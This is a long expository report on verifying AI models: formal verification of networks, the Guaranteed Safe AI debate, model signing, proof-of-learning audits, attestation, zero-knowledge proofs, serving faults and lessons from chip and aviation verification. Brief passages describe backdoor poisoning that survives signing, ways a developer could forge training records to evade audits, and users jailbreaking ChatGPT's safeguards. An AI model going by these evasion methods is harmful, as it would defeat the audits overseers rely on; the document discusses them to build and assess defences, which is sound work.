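The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they use attention, the mechanism behind language models, which combines more kinds of nonlinear functions than a ReLU network does. Difficulty also depends on which cases are chosen. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, whereas the designers of the transformer set removed the cases that a simple method could prove. They had also made the transformers unusually shallow and narrow to give verifiers a chance. The 94% therefore applies to problems chosen for a competition and is weak evidence of how verifiers would perform on an arbitrary network.

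Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Almost none of those cases have counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. On two other sets, ACT gave 10 incorrect answers. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

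A proof about a network's mathematics may also not apply to the software that runs it, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems that include rounding, but its largest network has only 170,000 weights.

The larger Olmo 3 model has about 230 times as many weights as VGG16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the competition's transformers. A model that large might be verified by dividing the work across GPUs, as is done in training. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of doing this on two GPUs. Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations halved the memory needed on each GPU but made the bounds useless in deeper networks. In one network with three divided sections, they were off by more than 700. Dividing only the stored weights gave exactly the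 same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

That saving disappeared once branch-and-bound began, because the verifier then stores an adjustable slope for each neuron in each open case. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes filled about 1.5 gigabytes. The next step is to divide the slopes across GPUs, but adding GPUs would not stop the number of cases from growing exponentially.

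Some researchers pursue narrower claims about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes an explanation of how a network handles one input and proves that it also holds for nearby inputs. The paper works out how to extend such proofs to models the size of GPT-2, from 2019. A transformer's normalisation layers limit how large their outputs can get, which stops the proof's bounds from widening indefinitely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks to limit the probability of unsafe behaviour rather than prove it impossible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching types of transformer to simpler abstract machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand.

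### Nobody can write down "harmless"

Even if a verifier could handle a model of any size, someone would still have to define S, the set of acceptable outputs. For a collision-avoidance network, a few inequalities between five output numbers define S. For a chatbot, the definition would have to separate every harmless reply from every harmful one, and nobody has written such a definition.

The sentence-classification problems in VNN-COMP show how easily a formal property can fail to capture the meaning of text. Their designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variants with the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN resolved every case, proving 418 and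 finding counterexamples for 662. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless, and a new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the word "properties" rather than "specifications" for what current tools check. A newer version of the competition's input language can express relations between several networks, but it still describes only numbers and can't express what a sentence will lead someone to do.

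*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why harmful advice is hard to define. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, such as the medicines a person already takes. A developer could instead require that a model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about borderline cases. Honesty raises similar problems, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

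A team could use a second network to define harm and prove that the model never writes anything this network classifies as harmful. The proof would inherit all of the second network's mistakes, just as reinforcement learning inherits a grader's mistakes.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods that would give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. They argue that testing cannot provide one, and point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their approach needs three components:

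- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or, most ambitiously, a simplification of physics with a proof that it leaves out nothing relevant. A specification might be a handwritten rule for one task or a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person".

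The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An error rate of one in 1,000 per step guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

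The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the proposal can treat the network as a black box and does not require a proof about its weights. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, agrees in a comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proving properties of transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He wants a "gatekeeper" that accepts an AI system's solution only if it comes with a proof that the solution meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation, even though finding one can be very hard.

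### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

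He also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing, since a map of a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. If the danger starts at 80 degrees, for example, it is enough for the model to show that the temperature will stay below 50. Omohundro answers the virus example in a similar way. A DNA synthesiser could be restricted to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, and proving that it makes only those sequences requires no simulation of the body.

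These replies work when a cautious limit still leaves room for useful action. They are much weaker for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. But somebody could misuse almost any useful answer, so a sufficiently cautious model of people would block nearly everything, and a more permissive one would have to predict people well. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, and her temperature example doesn't show how.

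Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might not be able to inspect and trust such a model. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and turned down co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the approach "vaporware" and complained that its advocates cite narrow, well-understood tasks to argue that it is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, would test it.

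### What AI-written proofs have changed

Omohundro predicted in early 2025 that AI would soon make proofs widely available. He has turned out to be closer to the truth than Dickson, who expected AI progress to come too late to help much with formal verification. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs, with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three languages for checked proofs. AI systems have since proved properties of software that people use.

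AI can now write verifiers. Two researchers built vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It solved 3,108 cases, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main track.

Proofs that are easy to produce make the gatekeeper more practical, at least for tasks such as programming, where someone can state exactly what the result must do. They are less useful for proving properties of the network itself. Daggitt (2026) warns that writing a network into a proof assistant such as Lean can crash it, because even small networks have tens of millions of weights. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a way around this for a toy example. His team extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved the code correct for all numbers. Users would then run the code instead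 of the network. This works only if what the network learned fits into a program of manageable size.

In the tests by Bursuc and colleagues, the models started from a finished specification. A stronger prover would not supply the missing definition of harm. If an AI system wrote that definition, people would still have to check that it matched what they intended. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to that use would lose out to those building general systems.

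## Establishing which model was trained and which is served

A proof about a network's weights, like a test score, applies to one particular file. Neither shows which data and code produced the file, or whether users are getting answers from it. How much evidence is needed to establish these facts depends on who is asking. Developers can rely on their own records, but customers have to worry about everyone who handled the file before it reached them. An auditor may see all the records but suspect that some are false, and an outsider may see none of them and trust nobody involved.

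### Records for the developer's own use

The simplest check is to compare hashes. If the team that tested a model and the team that serves it compute the same hash from their files, the files are identical, because nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same modern hash. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing an 8-billion-weight Llama model and its optimizer records took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. The developer has to trust only its own computers and whoever recorded the hash.

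A team also needs a provenance record, a tamper-evident account of the data, code and steps behind a model, because a hash doesn't reveal where a file came from. In ordinary software, the in-toto format lets the person or machine responsible for each step sign a statement listing the hashes of the step's input and output files. Suppose one statement links dataset A and training code B to checkpoint C, and another links C to the exported file D. If the team later finds poisoned documents in A, it knows that D is affected.

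SLSA, a set of security levels for software builds, sets rules for provenance records, which describe how software was built. At the lowest level, a record only has to exist. At higher levels, the build system has to sign it and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building. These records are harder to check for a model than for a program, since rebuilding a program may take minutes while repeating a large training run takes weeks. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces a free signing tool for models, describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

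SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing a product's components, including models and datasets. A list helps a team find every product that uses a faulty library, which is useful because many silent errors come from outside the team's own code. In a draft Internet standard, Sharif objects that the two formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A signature would prove who wrote the list, but not that the list is complete.

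### What a signature tells a customer

Customers who download a model need to know that nobody replaced or altered it on the way. The developer signs the model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. The signing program lists every file in the release, such as the weights, settings and tokenizer, with its hash, and then signs the list. Signing every file matters because a changed tokenizer can ruin a model even if its weights are intact.

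Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign a fake model. Sigstore therefore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and ties that certificate to the identity of a developer or training job. It also stores each signature in a public log, so anyone watching the log can detect an insider who signs an unauthorised model. Signing takes little more work than hashing. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still carried an "alpha" label. The customer has to trust the developer and the certificate system. Google (2025), which helped to build the tool, notes that the guarantee also assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

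A valid signature is no evidence about how a model behaves. Suppose an attacker adds enough poisoned documents to the training data to plant a trigger phrase, and the developer signs the finished model without noticing the attack. Every customer's signature check succeeds, and the trigger still works. Conversely, changing one weight in a clean, signed model from 0.020020 to 0.020142, the next value that bfloat16 can store, would completely change the hash and make the check fail, though almost certainly no user would notice a difference in behavior.

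### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor who doubts the developer's records can repeat some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the developer save checkpoints during training and record which examples went into each batch. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The logging requires no change to the model or the training method.

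Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that others soon showed it can take much less. A verifier who reruns part of the training has to accept small differences from the recorded weights, because different hardware gives slightly different results, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. To save effort, the original method reran the segments with the largest weight changes, so a forger could avoid detection by faking segments with small changes.

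*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the published attacks and the harder question of whether a developer trained on the data it declares. In one attack, the forger picks "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model. In another, the forger designs training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues block both by deriving the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character in the data changes the starting weights and the whole order, so the forger can't plan around them.

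They also found a quick way to spot invented checkpoints. Models briefly memorise text they have just seen, which a verifier can measure for a text d and weights W as

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out text}-\text{loss on }d$$

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.20, and a text from the seventh segment has a loss of 3.20 at checkpoint 6 and 3.12 at checkpoint 7. Its memorisation score jumps from 0 to 0.08 just after the model trained on it. If a forger made checkpoint 7 by averaging two other checkpoints, the jump is missing. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training computation. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in public models with up to a billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models.

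The memorisation test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the weights moved unusually far, which would prompt an auditor to rerun that segment. A smaller addition would escape detection, and they acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, which may need only a few hundred documents. The method also excludes reinforcement learning, a central part of how current models learn, because nobody knows the data in advance. The auditor also needs the data, weights and code, and hardware similar enough to repeat a segment.

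### How many segments to rerun

The auditor should choose segments only after the developer can no longer change the record. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer publish a hash covering all the checkpoints from each pass through the data. The verifier then draws segments with a random number that did not exist when the trainer published the hash. As with sampling training episodes, the chance of finding at least one false segment is $1-(1-s)^k$, where s is the share of false segments and k is the number rerun. For a run of 1,000 segments, the exact chances are slightly higher because the verifier never draws the same segment twice:

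| False segments | Rerun 10 (1%) | Rerun 50 (5%) | Rerun 300 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 97% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Rerunning 5% of Olmo 3's training would cost about $140,000 and would almost certainly expose a developer that had faked a tenth of it. But a developer that hid its poisoned documents in a single segment would have a 95% chance of passing. The table's figures also depend on the verifier recognising a false segment after rerunning it, which is doubtful for small changes unless the results have to match exactly.

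Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Gradient statistics exposed strong tampering, but none of the statistical detectors they tried recognised a fabricated run that reused genuine statistics. Rerunning segments of the training detected such runs and took under 1.5 seconds per submission. To use the statistics, the verifier also had to train a reference model, which brought the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of a full retraining. For a model the size of Olmo 3, only rerunning segments would be practical.

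### Making the rerun match exactly

Ordinary determinism lets a developer repeat its own run, but an auditor often has different chips. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit numbers:

$$65504\times1+1\times0.001-65504\times1+1\times0.001$$

The exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0, because they add and round the terms differently.

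One solution is to train in higher precision and round the result of each layer. This removes most differences between chips, but occasionally two chips get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. Three types of GPU then produced identical weights for an image model and for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, and GPT-2's log grew by about 20 megabytes per step.

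Exact matching also makes it possible to settle disputes without repeating the whole run. In Arun and colleagues' system, a client gives the same job to two providers and compares hashes of the results. If the hashes differ, both providers divide the run into, say, 20 parts and reveal a hash for each. The client finds the first part where they disagree, which the providers divide again. In a run of 8,000 steps, this narrows the dispute to 400 steps, then 20, then one. The providers then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation with different outputs, and the client recalculates only that operation.

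Arun and colleagues made results match across chips by fixing the order of additions, which added about 60% to the training time of a model with a billion weights. A client who hires two providers therefore pays for the equivalent of roughly 3.2 ordinary runs. The method guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises.

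Badash and colleagues' system requires no extra work from the developer. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs add and round, and wrote a program that reproduces those chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. In their tests, its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit, including for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs, so the program suits an auditor who checks a small sample. Reproducing a full training step would also require matching all the other operations and the communication between chips.

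### Evidence from the hardware

An outsider who can't see the training records may still be able to check which software was loaded, if they trust the chip maker. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The chip measures the software as it loads, typically by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an attestation. The outsider compares the measurement with that of the program the developer claims to run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its GPUs and the links between them.

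Such environments add little overhead when a model answers users' requests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training is harder to protect because it involves many more chips. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train a large model entirely inside such environments.

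In one approach, a provider fine-tunes a customer's model at full speed on ordinary GPUs, saves the model's state at regular boundaries, and sends the customer hashes. Later, the customer picks small blocks at random, for example four layers over three steps, and a protected processor at the provider reruns them. The customer learns whether the blocks match without seeing the weights. The comparison allows for rounding, so very small deviations could pass.

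Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in several other parties. The outsider relies on the manufacturer to keep its keys secret and on the cloud company to guard the machines against physical attack. The list of approved software must also be up to date, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a key extracted from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering, which is a serious weakness when the party being checked owns the building where the chips are.

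### Zero-knowledge proofs

An outsider who trusts neither the developer nor the chip maker can ask for a zero-knowledge proof. This mathematical proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the hidden inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them.

Most of the computation in a language model consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets someone verify a sum without adding up all its terms. Take the function

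$$g(x,y)=2x+3y+xy$$

and suppose the developer claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The developer adds up only the two values of y and sends the remaining formula, 5x + 3. The verifier checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 3 + 8 = 11, and then picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 23. The developer now sends g(4, y) = 8 + 7y, and the verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23. Finally, the verifier picks a random y, say 5, and confirms that the last formula and the original function both give 43.

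A developer who falsely claimed 12 might send 6x + 3, which agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. Choosing x at random from an enormous range would almost certainly expose the lie by the last step. A sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. In a real proof, the last step depends on hidden weights, and the commitment prevents the developer from changing them.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but producing one takes far more computation than the work it covers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the largest demonstrations. The systems use different number formats and security levels, so the times are only roughly comparable:

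| What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning step that changes a small add-on (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights | up to 249 seconds |
| One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens (zkLLM) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| Text generated for a user (Attestable) | 31 billion weights | 1 second per 53 tokens |

The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving all of Olmo 3's training on the same cluster would take about 150 years. This estimate is optimistic because VeriLoRA leaves the main model's weights fixed. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof for training that updates every weight, which took 22 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million weights. Memory is another obstacle. One fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights required 2.9 terabytes in total, which fitted on one GPU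 only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving only a finished checkpoint's loss on a given text. The developer commits to the checkpoint before an auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The auditor learns nothing about how the developer trained the checkpoint, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers, and the developer may be serving users a different version.

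### From the tested model to the served one

Serving can go wrong even when every hash matches. The software around the weights divides them among chips, chooses each token from the model's probabilities and decides which server handles a request. Anthropic published unusually detailed information about three serving faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Requests affected | From introduction to fix |
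|---|---|---|
| Requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days |
| A wrong setting on some of Google's TPU chips made unlikely tokens probable | Share not published; three models | Up to 8 days |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Share not published; confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |

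The first fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among servers made the fault much more common. Once a user's request reached the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

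The third fault emerged in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024. Different parts of the program calculated with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable. The engineers thought they had fixed the cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which made serving slightly less efficient.

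The evaluations missed the first fault partly because it affected so few requests. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test and every misdirected request produces a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score falls by only 0.64 points, while the margin of error on 500 tasks is 3.5 points. Shrinking the margin to 0.64 points would take about 15,000 tasks. The drop at the 16% rate would be easy to see, but only if the test ran on the public service while the rate was that high. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

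A signature check would not have helped with the second and third faults, because the weights were intact. Attestation would have confirmed that the faulty software was running. A better check compares the probabilities behind a served answer with those from a trusted implementation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this comparison can often be exact. The verifier has to know the model, hardware and software, how the provider divided the work among chips, and how many requests were in the batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider needs to log only one extra number per pass through the model. Cankaya used an ordinary processor to reproduce every bit of a pass through a model with 4 billion weights. The method fails for a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

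An exact copy of the serving software would have the same bugs, including the compiler bug. To find that kind of bug, a developer needs to compare the software's outputs with those of an independent implementation, allowing for rounding differences. Anthropic's faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so such a comparison could have exposed the bug if it had used an affected batch size.

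In later cases, the tested and served models could differ for other reasons. With the incomplete exports of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a team could have tested the complete model and released a damaged one. Fallback models can also cause a mismatch, as when one took over some of Claude Fable 5.2's tasks in Agents' Last Exam. A leaderboard can exclude such tasks, but a customer whose request goes to a fallback model still gets an answer from a different model than the one with the published score. To detect this, the service has to record which model produced each answer.

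## How chip design and safety-critical software compare

Anthropic repaired its serving faults by changing software. A chip company can't rewire a chip it has already manufactured, and an aircraft maker can't wait for faults to appear in service. Both industries therefore do most of their checking before release, and they have refined it over decades. How much AI developers can borrow from them depends largely on whether someone can write down what the product must do.

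### From a specification to a finished chip

One small block found in many chips is a queue that holds up to eight items. One part of the chip writes items into it and another reads them out. The specification requires items to leave in the order they arrived. The queue must also refuse a write when it is full, unless a read frees a place in the same clock cycle.

Engineers describe the queue in a hardware language and simulate it with random reads and writes. They compare the outputs with those of a reference, a short program that does the same job without regard to speed or wiring. Ideally, a second engineer writes the reference from the specification, so that one person's misreading doesn't end up in both the design and the reference.

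Random inputs can still miss a fault. Suppose a chip design loses an item whenever a read and a write reach a full queue in the same cycle. If reads and writes each arrive at random in half of all cycles, the fault appears about once in 34 cycles. If writes arrive in a quarter of cycles and reads in three-quarters, the queue hardly ever fills, and the fault appears about once in 86 million cycles.

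Engineers guard against this by measuring coverage, which is how much of a design, program or input space the tests have exercised. Before testing, they list the situations that matter, including "read and write while full", and the simulator counts how often each one occurs. If a count stays at zero, the engineers change the mix of inputs.

Chip engineers also add assertions, which are rules the simulator checks in every cycle, such as "the queue never holds more than eight items". An assertion can expose a fault long before the fault causes a wrong output. TrainCheck's invariants work the same way during training, although chip engineers usually write their rules by hand from the specification.

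A formal tool can try to prove an assertion for every possible sequence of inputs. If c is the number of items in the queue at cycle t, two facts are enough:

$$c_0=0,\qquad c_t\le 8\;\Rightarrow\;c_{t+1}\le 8$$

The second fact holds because the design accepts a write into a full queue only when a read removes an item. Together, the two facts cover a run of any length. Such proofs suit small blocks but can become very slow on large ones, because each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. In *Raising RISC-V processor quality with formal verification*, Arditi (2023) writes that engineers can find hundreds or even thousands of bugs while developing a mid-range processor, and that some are too complex for simulation to reach. His employer, Codasip, designs such processors, which follow a published instruction set that a formal tool can use as a ready-made reference.

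Another program then translates the design into logic gates. It might replace (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with a AND (b OR c), which saves a gate. An equivalence checker proves that both versions always give the same result. It pairs up the places where the two versions store values and compares only the logic between them, much as TrainVerify cuts a training plan into stages. Engineers repeat this check when they later change the gates.

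Physical checks come next. One program checks every shape in the layout against the manufacturer's rules for the width of wires and the gaps between them. A second reconstructs the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the intended gates. A third adds up the delays along each path. In a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, a signal has 500 trillionths of a second to arrive, so engineers have to shorten a path that takes 520.

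Long before the layout is final, engineers load the whole design into an emulator, a machine that imitates the new chip with reprogrammable hardware. Suppose an operating system needs 10 billion cycles to start. A simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would take nearly four months, while an emulator running a million cycles a second would take less than three hours. Emulation exposes faults in how blocks work together, even when each block works on its own, just as a short training run at full size exposes memory shortages.

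Sign-off is the formal decision that a design has met its criteria and can go to manufacturing. The criteria typically include a coverage target, a result for every formal property, no serious open bugs and a written reason for each exception. AI now helps with much of this work. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the engineers in a 2026 survey use AI beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. A person still approves the design. Amit Chaurasiya, a verification manager at Qualcomm, says in Electronics For You's *Why AI Cannot Take the Blame for a $100 Million Chip Failure* that no AI company will take responsibility for a faulty chip.

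Even with written criteria, deciding when to stop testing takes judgement. *RISC-V Micro-Architectural Verification*, by erek, quotes an engineer who says a team can run all 432 million variants of a processor's instructions and still have tested only the decoder, the part that recognises them. Faults often depend on the order of instructions. The engineer says teams end up running real software until nothing breaks, and can't quantify when that point comes.

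### Tracing forbidden information

Some chip requirements concern what an output must not depend on. A chip that stores an encryption key, for instance, must not reveal it through the port that engineers use for debugging. If D is the output of that port, k the key and x all the other inputs, the requirement is

$$D(k,x)=D(k',x)\quad\text{for all }k,\,k'\text{ and }x$$

One way to check this is to place two copies of the circuit side by side, give them different keys but otherwise identical inputs, and have a formal verification tool search for a case in which the debug outputs differ. Another way is to attach a marker to the key and follow it through the gates. For example, in an AND gate with a secret input a and a public input b, the marker passes through only when b is 1, because the output then equals a. When b is 0, the output is 0 whatever a is.

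Redwood Research has proposed testing reward code by changing the chain of thought and recalculating the reward, which is the two-copy method without the proof. If c is the reasoning, y is the actions and answer, and R is the reward, the test checks whether R(c, y) = R(c′, y) for each replacement reasoning c′ that someone tries. A formal tool would also cover branches of the code that no test episode reaches, provided the reward code is an ordinary program of manageable size.

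When a model does the grading, the team has to check the model's inputs. Following markers through its weights is useless because almost every number inside it depends on all the text it has processed.

Both fields also have to allow some dependence. An encrypted message depends on the key by design, so chip engineers list the permitted routes. A reward likewise depends on the reasoning because the reasoning affects the answer, so the test holds the answer fixed. Some information leaks through channels other than the outputs. A key can leak through the time a calculation takes, and a penalty for slow episodes would make the reward depend on the reasoning's length even if no grader read the reasoning.

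This method transfers unusually well, because a team can state the requirement exactly without defining good behaviour.

### How often chips work the first time

Even after all this checking, the first manufactured version of a chip is often not good enough for production. Siemens and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers about their projects. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of chip respondents reported that their first version was good enough, known as first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

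Of the survey's 604 participants, 320 worked on chips and the rest on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reprogram. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people. The sampling error would then be about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, too little to explain the fall, but a change in who answered could explain part of it. Many participants designed processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

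Comparisons with older results are weaker still, because the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives an earlier result of 24% and a historical level of around 30%. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it benefits if customers believe the problem is growing. Its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, does acknowledge that the study doesn't establish a cause. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he writes that the 2024 decline was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy their chips and now design them.

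Engineers test the first version of a chip and, if it fails, order another, known as a respin, so a failed version seldom reaches customers. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which also sells design tools. He told Semiconductor Engineering that the survey had traced 70% of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes another cause. Separately tested parts can interact in ways that nobody wrote down, so a product can fail even after the team has reached its coverage targets and proved its formal properties.

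The survey is therefore fair evidence that modern chips are hard to get right, but not that verification has become worse. It should also lower expectations of what AI developers would gain by copying chip methods, because chipmakers who use those methods remove many faults but still rely on testing physical chips to find the rest.

### Requirements and tests in aircraft software

Aviation authorities generally want a failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore requires evidence of how a team specified, wrote and tested the software instead of setting a failure rate. The number of objectives the team must meet depends on the harm a fault could cause, from 71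 for the most critical software to none for software with no effect on safety.

The evidence starts with traceable requirements. Engineers break each system requirement into more detailed ones, link those to the code that implements them, and link both to tests. The links have to work in both directions so that engineers can find requirements that lack a test and code that no requirement calls for. They have to remove or justify such code.

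Structural coverage then measures how much of the code these tests exercise. Suppose the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing, should deploy if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or there is weight on them. One test with all three conditions true would run this line of code, but it would still pass if a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself:

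| Test | Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

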